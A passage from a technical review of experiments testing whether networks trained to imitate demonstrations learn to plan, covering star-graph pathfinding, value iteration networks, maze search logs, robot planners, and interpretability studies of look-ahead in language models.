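| Training | 2 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 20 | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prefixes | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Prefix hidden | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
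| Path reversed | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

To check that the networks had learned to follow edges, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first node. Except on graphs with 20 arms, the networks then followed that arm to its end in almost every case, whether or not it led to the goal.

Reversing the path makes the task easy because the network can then output the goal first and follow the only edge into each node. In the original order, it has to complete this chain of lookups internally before it outputs anything. The graphs and the network were the same in both cases, so the network evidently had the capacity to learn the individual lookups.

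The hidden-prefix control tested the shortcut more directly by replacing each correct earlier node with a meaningless token during training, so the network had to predict all the nodes from the graph and the goal alone. GPT-2 Large solved 99.0% of the problems with five arms. Its accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, as one would expect if it had learned to work backwards. But the two smaller networks scored 0% on these graphs, and most of the networks that failed without the shortcut could not even fit their training data. GPT-2 Large could therefore learn to look ahead, but hiding the prefix does not reliably teach networks to do so.

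### Too much supervision or too few easy cases

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with ten times as much data and then looked for other causes. None of the 11 training runs succeeded at any number of arms from two to five. Training also failed when the network had to predict only the first node, as it had in Bachmann and Nagarajan's own test. That version has no path to follow, so edge-following cannot interfere directly with the first choice. According to both papers, the shortcut does harm by using up the training signal from the later nodes. This does not explain why the goal alone is not enough to learn from.

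Frydenlund found that success depends heavily on how the problem is written. When each arm's edges stayed together in order and the goal came before the graph, all 11 runs succeeded at every size. A network can find the first node of an intact arm by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal, so this success doesn't demonstrate planning. Shuffled edges create an additional problem for a standard language model. Each token can draw information only from earlier tokens, so the network needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first in the list. Frydenlund proved that such a model can still represent a solution.

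Models without that restriction did better. An encoder-only transformer, whose tokens can all draw on one another, learned the task in at least 91% of runs at each size. Its training hid random nodes of the path and repeated each graph with a different goal, which made it clear that the goal matters. An encoder–decoder model that received correct prefixes also learned the task in a minority of runs, so correct prefixes do not always prevent learning.

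In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) went on to teach the task to standard language models. One method was to name a random node on the arm as the goal instead of always naming the last. Another was to mix arms of different lengths. Both make the task learnable on small graphs, even though the network can still use the shortcut of following edges to predict every later node. The shortcut is therefore not the sole cause of the failure.

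These changes add easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is the second node on an arm, one backward lookup finds the first. A network that has learned this lookup needs only one more to handle a goal at the third node, and so on. In the original task, every problem needs the full chain of lookups. The network might have learned shorter chains by predicting the later nodes, but it learns to follow edges instead. This explanation fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's control, since predicting the later nodes without a prefix also requires shorter chains. However, Frydenlund acknowledges that none of the methods works well as the graphs grow, and that there is still no explanation for why the easier versions are necessary.

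Frydenlund also questions whether the task tests planning at all. In one experiment, the network first had to list the first and last node of every arm in pairs, which involves no decision about where to go. It learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. It could identify the nodes next to the start and the nodes at the ends, but it couldn't match them. The hard part seems to be reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges. This is a good reason not to generalize from the path-star task to planning in ordinary text, where earlier words often give clues about later ones. It matters less for Krueger's argument, because a planner needs to work out what its actions lead to, and training failed to produce that ability here even though the rule is simple.

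### Training targets that include the future

If a network learns the wrong thing from predicting the later nodes, one remedy is to change what it has to predict. In multi-token prediction, a network has separate outputs that predict the next several tokens from the same prefix. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary next-token training on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Networks trained on the next token alone stayed at 50% accuracy at every data size and network size tested. Networks trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with 500,000 training examples. They still produced their answers one token at a time after training, so the improvement came from what they had learned.

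Huang and colleagues analyse the smallest case mathematically, with two arms of three nodes and a two-layer network. The middle node is the difficult one to predict. To find it, the first layer has to locate the goal, and the second has to find the edge leading into it. Next-token training entangles the signals for the two layers, which makes both steps difficult to discover. The extra output has to predict the goal itself, which gives the first layer its own training signal. Once that layer attends to the goal, the second has only one lookup to learn. The proof therefore gives a case in which training builds a backward procedure in stages.

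They also tested whether multi-token prediction helps only by blocking the shortcut, using trees that branch at every node, so that the previous node never determines the next. Next-token networks began to learn these trees as data and network size increased, but multi-token training was still better in most settings. On 3-SAT, the logic problem that Feng and Zhong used, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the network predicted seven tokens at once. On a number puzzle called Countdown, the gain was much smaller, from 60.3% to 64.9%.

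Training a network to predict several future tokens does not reliably solve the problem, though. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a network trained to predict four future tokens failed on star graphs with five arms of five nodes each. Only a network that also learned to rank tokens by how soon they would appear reached perfect accuracy.

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the training data but not the network. In some examples, they inserted a later part of the path, between special markers, before the first choice. For the graph above, the network might have to predict 50, then 41 and 18 between markers, and then 95, 41, 18 and 3. It has to predict the inserted nodes too, and it can't find 41 by following an edge from 95, because 95 comes later.

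With 200,000 examples, this raised accuracy from 20% to 100% on five arms of five nodes, and from 5% to 100% on 20 arms. The network did this even when it answered directly, without first writing an inserted piece, so it had learned to make the first choice internally. On two arms of ten nodes, it still scored 50% when it answered directly. It reached 91% only when it first wrote a later part of the path as a subgoal and the inserted pieces had varied at random during training. For longer arms, most of the benefit came from letting the network write part of its plan in its output.

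These methods are still imitation, because the targets come from the demonstrator's path. The same demonstrations can apparently teach a network either to guess or to look ahead, depending on which parts of the path it must predict and what it receives as input.

### More data and larger networks

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether more data would be enough for next-token training to succeed. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the failure as persisting "even with sufficient amounts of data" and attributes it to optimization. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) found that next-token networks can learn the task from a constant supply of new graphs, but that the number of examples they need rises steeply with graph size. They stopped each run at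 50 million examples.

The two findings may not conflict, because Trainin and colleagues also trained their networks to predict the tokens of the graph description. They report that next-token networks depend critically on this additional signal. Frydenlund's 2025 baseline failed on graphs of only nine nodes after 100 million examples, but it used a much smaller network, so the effect of the data is hard to isolate.

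Trainin and colleagues compared these networks with diffusion models, which start from a fully hidden path and can fill in its nodes in any order. The diffusion models needed far fewer examples, and they filled in the path from the goal backwards, so each step was a single lookup. When they had to predict only the first node, they needed about as many examples as the next-token networks. Diffusion models don't always learn the backward order, though. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), which used graphs with five arms of five nodes, the models learned it in some training runs but guessed forwards in others.

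Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested the effect of scale most directly. They trained networks to output only the first node, in a single forward pass, on problems of one fixed depth. Depth is the number of nodes after the start in each arm, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's five-node arms have depth four. A network passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms between two and ten.

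| Network | How it learned the task | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer succeeded at depth three and failed at depth four, which is consistent with the original result. Extra layers or attention heads did not help. Much larger networks can solve Bachmann and Nagarajan's five-node arms, but an enormous increase in size added only a few more steps. The figure for GPT-5.4 may understate what it could learn, because Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune it. Newer models may also get further.

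The training curves also show that a network first learns to output any neighbour of the start, which is no better than guessing. It then either learns the whole procedure and jumps to perfect accuracy, or fails by memorizing the training graphs.

### A short planner that training does not find

The path-star task separates two claims in Krueger's argument, that a planner is the shortest model of the demonstrator and that training will find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their networks until they fitted the training data perfectly, including the first nodes. Since the networks then guessed on new graphs, they must have memorized those first choices. Recording one choice among five takes 2.32 bits, so 200,000 choices take about 464,000 bits. The backward procedure uses four lookups, and even at a generous 4,000 bits each, it takes only 16,000 bits. Gradient descent arrived at the memorized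 choices even though the planner was about 29 times shorter, fitted the data equally well and would have worked on every new graph.

Xu and colleagues found that large language models trained directly on problems of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, while models trained only at depth five learned a procedure that still beat guessing at depths up to eight. The networks could therefore run a procedure that worked at these depths, at least some of the time, but could not discover it from the deeper problems. This counts against the objection that the short procedure isn't simple in practice because a network cannot easily carry it out. When the training answers spelled out the backward steps, models solved problems with 20 steps after only 20 training updates, though they wrote the steps in their output instead of completing them in one pass.

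Their errors on deeper problems suggest that their ability to run the procedure is also limited. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on graphs deeper than those it was trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes farther along the correct arm. It had apparently started at the goal and worked backwards, but stopped before reaching the first node.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the failure extends to stories. A novelist may decide on the secret motive for a betrayal before writing the betrayal, but a network trained on the finished text can predict the later explanation from the events before it, and may never learn to plan the motive in advance. They did not test this, and Frydenlund doubts that the difficulty carries over to more complex tasks. Natural demonstrations usually vary in how much look-ahead they require. Leela's policy network has to predict a single choice without being shown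 what follows, much like the first-node version of the star-graph task, where training fails. But its training positions range from immediate checkmates to long combinations, so it could have learned to look one move ahead before learning to look further. Nobody has tested whether this mixture made its look-ahead learnable, for example by training the same network only on positions whose solutions are equally long.

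## Maze solvers trained on a planner's answers or on its working

Networks trained on finished paths through star-shaped graphs usually guessed, but they learned quickly once the training answers included the backward steps. Mazes allow a fuller comparison. A path-finding program can supply its moves alone or with a record of the search that produced them. Engineers can also build a planning procedure into the imitator and let it learn the rest from moves. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) recommends mazes as a test because a standard search can solve any layout, while an imitator can't succeed by making its path resemble one from its training data.

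### Copying the moves alone

In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022), Yang, Abbeel and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 40 mazes, with one demonstrated route through each, and tested them on 10 new ones. The networks received the walls, the goal and the agent's position, and had to predict the demonstrator's next move. In mazes of 32 by 32 squares, networks trained by behavioural cloning never reached the goal in a new maze, although their success rate on the training mazes was close to 100%.

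The network had memorized its routes, but this is little evidence for or against Krueger's argument. By the earlier rough estimates of description length, a list of 40 routes with 50 turns each takes about as many bits as a path-finder. A preference for short models would therefore not strongly favor the path-finder until the network had been trained on many more mazes.

Distance is a problem for newer methods too. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) tested several kinds of cloning on increasingly distant goals along a route. Every method did worse beyond a certain distance, and in the largest maze none reached the farthest goals. Reaching such a goal can require joining parts of about eight demonstrated routes. A planner could do this easily, but an imitator of single moves has no example of the whole journey to copy.

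### A planning loop inside the network

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, did not wait for a network to discover planning. They built in value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that gives each state *s* a value V(s), the total reward obtainable from there. It starts with every value at zero and repeats this update:

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

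R(s,a) is the immediate reward for action *a*, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The sum covers all possible next states.

A walker moves left or right along a corridor of five cells, with the goal in cell 5. It gets a reward of 1 for stepping into the goal, where it stops, and 0 for any other step. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

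| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After two updates | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After three updates | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the second update, stepping right from cell 3 earns nothing immediately but leads to a cell worth 1, so the total for that move is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The values spread backwards from the goal by one cell per update. To choose a move, the walker compares the totals in brackets from the last update. In cell 2, these are 0.81 for right and 0 for left. In cell 1, both are still zero after three updates, so a walker there needs a fourth. Tamar and colleagues therefore set the number of updates in proportion to the size of the grid.

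Each update fits into one layer of a convolutional network. The layer applies the same small set of weights at every square to combine the square's value with those of its neighbours, then takes the maximum over actions. The value iteration network repeats this layer with the same weights, which gives it the loop that ordinary networks lack. Training on a demonstrator's moves sets the weights, including those that assign a reward to each square. Although the demonstrations contained no rewards, the network learned a reward map that was very positive at the goal, very negative at obstacles and slightly negative everywhere else.

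Tamar and colleagues compared this design with two ordinary networks on new grids with randomly placed obstacles. All three learned by supervised training on optimal moves. A run counted as successful if the network reached the goal without hitting anything. The table also gives the share of moves that differed from the demonstrator's.

| Grid | Measure | Value iteration network | Ordinary convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
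|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | Successful runs | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| | Differing moves | 0.4% | 2% | 1% |
| 16 × 16 | Successful runs | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| | Differing moves | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| 28 × 28 | Successful runs | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |
| | Differing moves | 11% | 13% | 9% |

On the largest grids, the fully convolutional network matched more of the demonstrator's moves than the planning network did, but it failed almost eight times as often. Tamar and colleagues explain that the planning network's errors fall on less important parts of the route. For example, many open grids have several shortest paths, and taking a different one doesn't make the route longer. The ordinary networks learned the moves that were easy to predict but got the few important ones wrong.

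This is awkward for Krueger's argument, because imitation training scores each move separately. On these grids, the network without the planning loop matched more of the demonstrator's moves, so training would have done little to favour the network with the loop. The training loss might rank the networks differently, because it also depends on probabilities, while the measure here counts only whether the top choice matches. But the gap between imitation error and success is general, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, still lists it as a limitation of behavioural cloning.

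The planning network is also much deeper than the two ordinary ones, which might explain its advantage. To check, Tamar and colleagues gave each repetition of the loop its own weights. This version could represent the same computation, but it had to learn each copy of the step separately. With a fifth of the training data, its success rate on 16 × 16 grids was 91.9%, compared with 98.2% for the version with shared weights. With all the data, the figures were 95.6% and 99.3%. Having to learn the same step many times, which in theory weakens the case for planners in ordinary networks, therefore lowered the success rate in practice, and lowered it more when data were scarce.

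Planning helped less where the current situation already showed which move to make. In one test, the network followed links through a children's version of Wikipedia to find a page matching a query. When it started from the root of the category tree, where each page's topic shows which branch to take, it completed 1,030 of 2,000 searches, compared with 1,025 for a network without planning. When it started from a random page and might first have to go back up the tree, it completed 346 of 4,000, compared with 304 for the network without planning.

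Later work found limits to the design. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that, in an experiment with about 4,000 mazes, value iteration networks often got trapped at a local minimum of the value function and stopped moving. It also criticizes the design's assumption that every move is available in every square, even a move into a wall. When Yang and colleagues trained a value iteration network on their small sets of mazes, it generalized poorly. They point out that the original network had learned from 5,000 mazes with seven routes each, and that their own mazes consist of long, winding tunnels. A network with a built-in planning loop still has to learn how the walls and the goal should affect the plan.

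In the grid experiments, the final layers receive only the totals for the current square, so the plan determines the move. The rewards form an explicit map that an experimenter could inspect, or edit to change the goal. This makes the network a planner in a much clearer sense than Leela's policy network, although people designed the planning procedure and training supplied only its contents. The results support the claim that a planner is a good model of a path-finder's choices, but they don't show that training would produce a planner without a built-in planning procedure.

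### Copying snapshots of a search

Yang and colleagues' alternative, procedure cloning, trains the network on the demonstrator's intermediate results as well as its moves. Their demonstrator used breadth-first search, which visits all the squares one step from the start, then all the squares two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, and then traces the route back. After each stage, the researchers saved a snapshot of the grid that recorded which squares the search had visited, by which move, and which it had traced back through.

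If x₀ is the maze, x₁ to x_L are the snapshots and *a* is the final move, the training loss for one example is

−log p(a|x_L) − Σ log p(x_l|x_{l−1}), summed over the snapshots

Behavioural cloning would use a single loss term, −log π(a|x₀). At test time, the network receives only the maze. It produces the first snapshot, takes that as its next input, and repeats this until the traced route reaches its position in the maze. It then makes the move recorded there.

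Yang and colleagues report 100% accuracy on new layouts, using the same mazes on which behavioural cloning failed. One reason is that each example contains more information. A choice among four moves supplies at most two bits, while a snapshot of a 32 × 32 maze labels 1,024 squares. The steps are also much easier to learn. A square joins the search if a neighbour has joined and no wall is in the way. The network can apply this rule to every square at once and doesn't have to discover a long chain of steps from the final move alone.

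A control experiment separates these two advantages. The researchers trained another network to output the move and the search record side by side, without computing one from the other. It received the same extra information, which helped in the 16 × 16 mazes but not in the 32 × 32 ones. So it matters that the network uses the search record to choose its move. Procedure cloning guarantees this in the maze task, because the network chooses its move from the last snapshot alone.

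A network can also be trained on only part of the planner's working. Yang and colleagues used a demonstrator that ran 500 passes of Monte Carlo tree search before each move in a set of small video games. Recording the whole tree would have been unwieldy, so they kept only the best line the search found. The network first predicted an image of the game 15 steps ahead, then the moves leading to it in reverse order, ending with the move to make now. It did better than behavioural cloning when the games became harder or sometimes repeated the previous action at random. The record left out the rejected lines, so the network could learn to look ahead along one line without learning how the search had compared it with the others.

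### Writing out the search as text

A language model can copy a search the same way it copies any other text. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used the A-star algorithm, which always explores the square with the lowest sum of the distance already travelled and an estimate of the distance remaining. The program logged each square, with both distances, when it became a candidate and again when the search explored it. In a 3 × 3 example, the log has nine entries and includes one candidate that the search never explored. The finished route comes after the log.

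The researchers trained one group of transformers to write the planner's log and then the route, and another to write only the route. Most of the networks in the first group reproduced the entire log and route without a wrong token for more than 90% of new mazes, even though the text ran to thousands of tokens. Networks trained only on routes had about a tenth as much to write but did much worse, especially with 100,000 training examples or fewer. Making them larger did not close the gap, and the gap widened as the mazes grew.

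They ran the same comparison on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table gives the share of 200 new puzzles for which each network found a shortest solution at least once in 64 attempts.

| Parameters | Trained on solutions only | Trained on search and solution |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| 175 million | 90.0% | 93.2% |
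| 757 million | 92.2% | Not tested |

The differences are small here, and the networks trained on solutions alone did well. Lehnert and colleagues accept that such networks can learn to produce optimal plans if the training set is large and diverse enough. Krueger's claim could therefore still be true, because a network that solves new puzzles without writing out its search steps might be searching internally. It might also have learned good heuristics for a 7 × 7 board with two boxes, and success rates cannot distinguish these two explanations.

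In a final stage, the smallest network wrote 32 attempts at each training puzzle, and the researchers trained it further on the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution. This went beyond imitation because it selected examples for short, successful searches as well as resemblance to the demonstrator. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, found a shortest solution to 93.7% of the puzzles, with logs averaging 26.8% shorter than A-star's.

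### Correct answers from the wrong search

Searchformer writes out a search before it writes a route, but the route need not depend on that search, because the transformer can still refer back to the maze. The written search therefore suggests that Searchformer learned to plan but doesn't establish it.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's route depends on the search it writes out first. They trained transformers with half a billion parameters from scratch on logs of A-star searches through 30 × 30 mazes, then used a program to check whether each log the networks wrote was a valid search. The networks often gave a correct route after an invalid search. The researchers also swapped the logs between training mazes, so that each example contained a search through a different maze, followed by the correct route through its own. Networks trained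 on the swapped logs did about as well as those trained on correct logs, and better on kinds of maze that were not in the training data.

A search through a different maze contains no information about the route through the current one, so the benefit must have had another source. *Position* (2025), by the same group, suggests that the network may only need a consistent pattern in its training data. Alternatively, the extra tokens may give the network more forward passes in which to work out the route internally, whatever the tokens mean. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that the length of a log was largely unrelated to how hard the maze was, and that further training on successful answers raised accuracy without reliably making the logs more valid.

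These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Lehnert and colleagues' networks usually wrote a valid search, at least for mazes generated in the same way as those in training, and Yang and colleagues' network could not bypass its snapshots. But a valid log doesn't prove that the network used it. An intervention like those on Leela would test this directly, by changing the log halfway through and checking whether the route changes to match. Until someone does this, a written search shows that a network has learned to imitate the record of planning, but not whether it uses that record to plan.

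### Robots that search before they move

Recent work on robot imitation has gone back to building in a search, now with learned models of the world. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, started with a cloned policy that proposes the robot's next eight movements. Their system, SAILOR, then looks for a correction to the proposal. It samples 256 random corrections, uses a learned world model to predict what would follow from each, and gives it the score

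score = Σ γ^h · R(z_{t+h}) + γ^8 · V(z_{t+8}), with h running from 0 to 7

Here z is a predicted state, R is a learned reward and V is a learned estimate of the rewards after the eight steps. The search concentrates its samples around the best corrections and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out the first movement, and the search starts again. The reward model learns to give high scores to states from the demonstrations and low scores to states from the robot's own attempts, so the search favors outcomes like the demonstrator's.

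On 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or putting a can in the right bin, SAILOR succeeded more often than the policy cloned from the same demonstrations. On three of the tasks, the researchers gave the cloned policy up to 200 demonstrations, between five and ten times as many as SAILOR had. The cloned policy's performance levelled off at around 100 demonstrations and remained below SAILOR's. In one illustration, the researchers let the cloned policy fail, returned the robot to a point shortly before failure was certain, and had SAILOR take over, which completed the task.

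But SAILOR also practised for 100,000 to 500,000 steps in the simulator, while the cloned policy never practised. Jain and colleagues therefore included a third system, which used its practice to adjust the policy directly and had no world model or search. Even with five times as much practice, it did not match SAILOR. Practice alone is therefore unlikely to explain SAILOR's advantage, although the two systems' learning methods also differed in other ways. SAILOR also periodically trained its underlying policy to copy the results of its own search, much as Leela's policy network does, and this improved its performance.

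*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, because both of its imitators practised and learned a reward from the demonstrator. One used the reward only to train a policy, and the other also used it to plan while driving. Both learned from four recorded drives of a simulated car, all starting within a metre of the same point. When the car could start anywhere in a 40 × 40 metre area, the planner coped with far more starting positions than the policy did. The planner looked at most three metres ahead and used a learned value function to estimate what lay beyond that. It also had an approximate model of how the car moves, so it was given some information that the policy had to learn through practice.

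*Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) tests a network that first generates a small image of the solution path and then outputs moves based on it. The paper uses mazes with several equally short routes, where a network that learned an average plan might blend two routes into one that goes nowhere. It reports that generating a plan first works better in new mazes than going straight to the moves. The image shows the finished route but not the search that found it, so the network has to work out the whole route before the first move without being shown how.

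### What records of human choices leave out

Records of human behaviour usually contain the answers and very little of the working. A chess database lists the moves played but not the lines the players considered and rejected. A driving recording shows the turns a driver took but not the routes the driver compared. Training on such data resembles behavioural cloning in a maze, and a network can learn to plan from it only by reconstructing the steps that the data leaves out.

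Some records reveal more about the thinking behind a decision. The thinking times that Allie learned to predict show which chess moves took effort, and a worked solution in mathematics gives intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues suggest asking human demonstrators to explain the thinking behind their decisions. A log of A-star's search includes every square it considers, but people tend to leave out their dead ends, may not remember them, and may give reasons that they thought of afterwards. A network trained on explanations learns how people describe their planning, which may be only loosely related to how they plan.

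Demonstrators' behaviour can reveal more of their working if they have to gather information while being recorded. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes hiding part of the scene from human demonstrators in a maze video game and in a robot task of fitting a peg into a hole. The demonstrators explored more, and networks that cloned them did better on new versions of both tasks. A demonstrator who can see the whole maze goes straight to the exit, so an imitator learns only that route, but a restricted view makes the demonstrator search, which the imitator can copy. The paper cautions that hiding too much could make demonstrators wander almost at random.

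Written text falls between these extremes. A language model's training data include proofs, arguments and step-by-step instructions, but also much finished work that doesn't show how it was planned. A rhyming poem, for example, contains only the words the poet kept, in reading order, even though she may have chosen the last word of a line first.

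## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

A language model can write the second line of a rhyming couplet by adding one word at a time and looking for a rhyme at the end, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing a line that leads up to it. Both methods can produce the same line, so researchers have to examine the network's activations to tell them apart. They found that one commercial model clearly looks ahead to the rhyme, but most of the smaller models they tested rhyme without doing so.

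### "Rabbit" at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the calculations of Haiku's feed-forward layers in a more readable form. This network has 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at any time. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. The researchers traced which features had influenced the output, then tested the result by changing the corresponding activations in Haiku itself.

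At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two words that rhyme with it, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the rhyme and for the meaning combining at the last word. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it.

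The researchers could also insert a word. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the next line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Without intervention, Haiku followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In the carrot poem, the researchers tried the same kind of intervention at each token in turn, and it affected the last word only at the line break.

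Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their second network may lack some of these features, or Haiku may not always plan. They describe their case studies as existence proofs and say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### A target word without a search

This is look-ahead in the same sense as in chess, because the planned last word influences the earlier choice of "like". In one respect the evidence goes further than for Leela's network, because replacing the planned word in Haiku produces a new line that leads to the new word. That comes close to showing a planner in the full sense, but the goal is narrow, since the model only has to reach one word by the end of a line.

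The experiments do not show search. Haiku has at least two candidates for the last word, but there is no evidence that it works out a line for each and picks the better one. The sound of the first line could activate several rhymes, the mention of a carrot could strengthen "rabbit", and the model could then use the strongest candidate without comparing lines. Writing towards a chosen last word doesn't require search either, because a network that has learned which words tend to follow "rabbit" could also have learned which words tend to lead up to it.

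Assistants like Haiku are trained not only to imitate text but also with rewards for whole responses, which directly favor preparing a good ending. Lindsey and colleagues ran the rhyme experiments only on the finished model, so the results cannot show whether the planning was already there after pretraining.

### One word ahead

Imitation alone rewards a little look-ahead. A researcher who worked on the Haiku paper gives an example in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". Predicting "An" rather than "A" requires information that the next word will begin with a vowel.

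Suppose a text continues with "an astronomer". A network that does not predict the noun in advance might give "an" a probability of 10%, because "a" is more common, for a loss of 2.30 on that token. A network that has already identified "astronomer" might give "an" 95%, for a loss of 0.05. Training on ordinary text therefore favours identifying the noun one word early, even though no one rewards the network for the sentence as a whole.

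Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for this mechanism in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". To count as planning, a representation of the future word must cause the model both to output that word later, which they call forward planning, and to choose earlier words that suit it, such as "an" before "accountant", which they call backward planning. Without the second condition, the model might represent the future word without that representation affecting the words before it.

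All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct, but only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had correctly chosen it, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where a model had failed to choose it. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a", which a model can get right by choosing "a" by default.

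The smaller models could often work out the answer but did not use it in time to choose the words before it. In another task, some dogs leave and the model has to write how many remain. Small models correctly answered that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog", because the number had not influenced the verb. Results were weaker on a Spanish task in which the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la". Even the larger models had few features for the coming noun, and changing those features had little effect. These models therefore seem to learn to look one word ahead separately for each construction, rather than as a general skill.

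All five models had received instruction tuning, which is further training on how to respond to requests. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions, which had only pretraining. These were slightly better at choosing "an" but considerably worse at choosing "is" in the dog task. This may be because the article task resembles ordinary text, while tuning often focuses on arithmetic. Pretraining can evidently teach a network to choose the right article, but the comparison covers only outputs, so it does not show that the base versions use the same features.

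### Computed for later, or useful now

A network's activations can help it predict distant words even if the network isn't planning for them. When reading a news report about a trial, a network might represent the topic "law" because this helps it predict the next word. The same representation will also help it predict the word "verdict" ten words later.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such incidental help "breadcrumbs". They contrast it with "pre-caching", where a network computes something at one token because it will be useful at a later one, even if it is irrelevant now. Next-token training can produce pre-caching because later tokens read the activations of earlier ones. If ℓ_i is the loss at token i, training adjusts the computation at that token in the direction that reduces

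ℓ_i + (ℓ_{i+1} + ℓ_{i+2} + … + ℓ_n)

The terms in brackets are the losses at later tokens, and only they can train the model to prepare for those tokens. Wu and colleagues removed the influence of these terms in what they call myopic training. The model can still use earlier activations when it processes later tokens, but training never adjusts those activations to make them more useful later. If breadcrumbs are the whole explanation, myopic training should do about as well as ordinary training.

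The first experiment used a task designed to need preparation. At each step, the network receives a random number x and usually just has to repeat it. With probability p, it must instead output the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, but it can easily compute one at each step and save it. An ordinary two-layer network learned to do this, and probes found the sine of the current number in its activations. When p was 0.01, its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network computed the sines in advance even though about 90% of them are never needed at that setting (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90).

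Wu and colleagues got a very different result with ordinary text. They trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Myopic training raised the loss by 0.12, while removing access to earlier tokens raised it by 2.05. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare for later tokens. In another test, a network read its context from the ordinary network and could use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary network's loss on the current token by only about 0.02.

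The gap grew with model size when the researchers continued training existing models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. It could also be large in arithmetic. When they padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros to a length of ten, the myopic network's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, while the ordinary network reached 99%. The zeros are trivial to predict, so the ordinary network can use those tokens to work on later digits.

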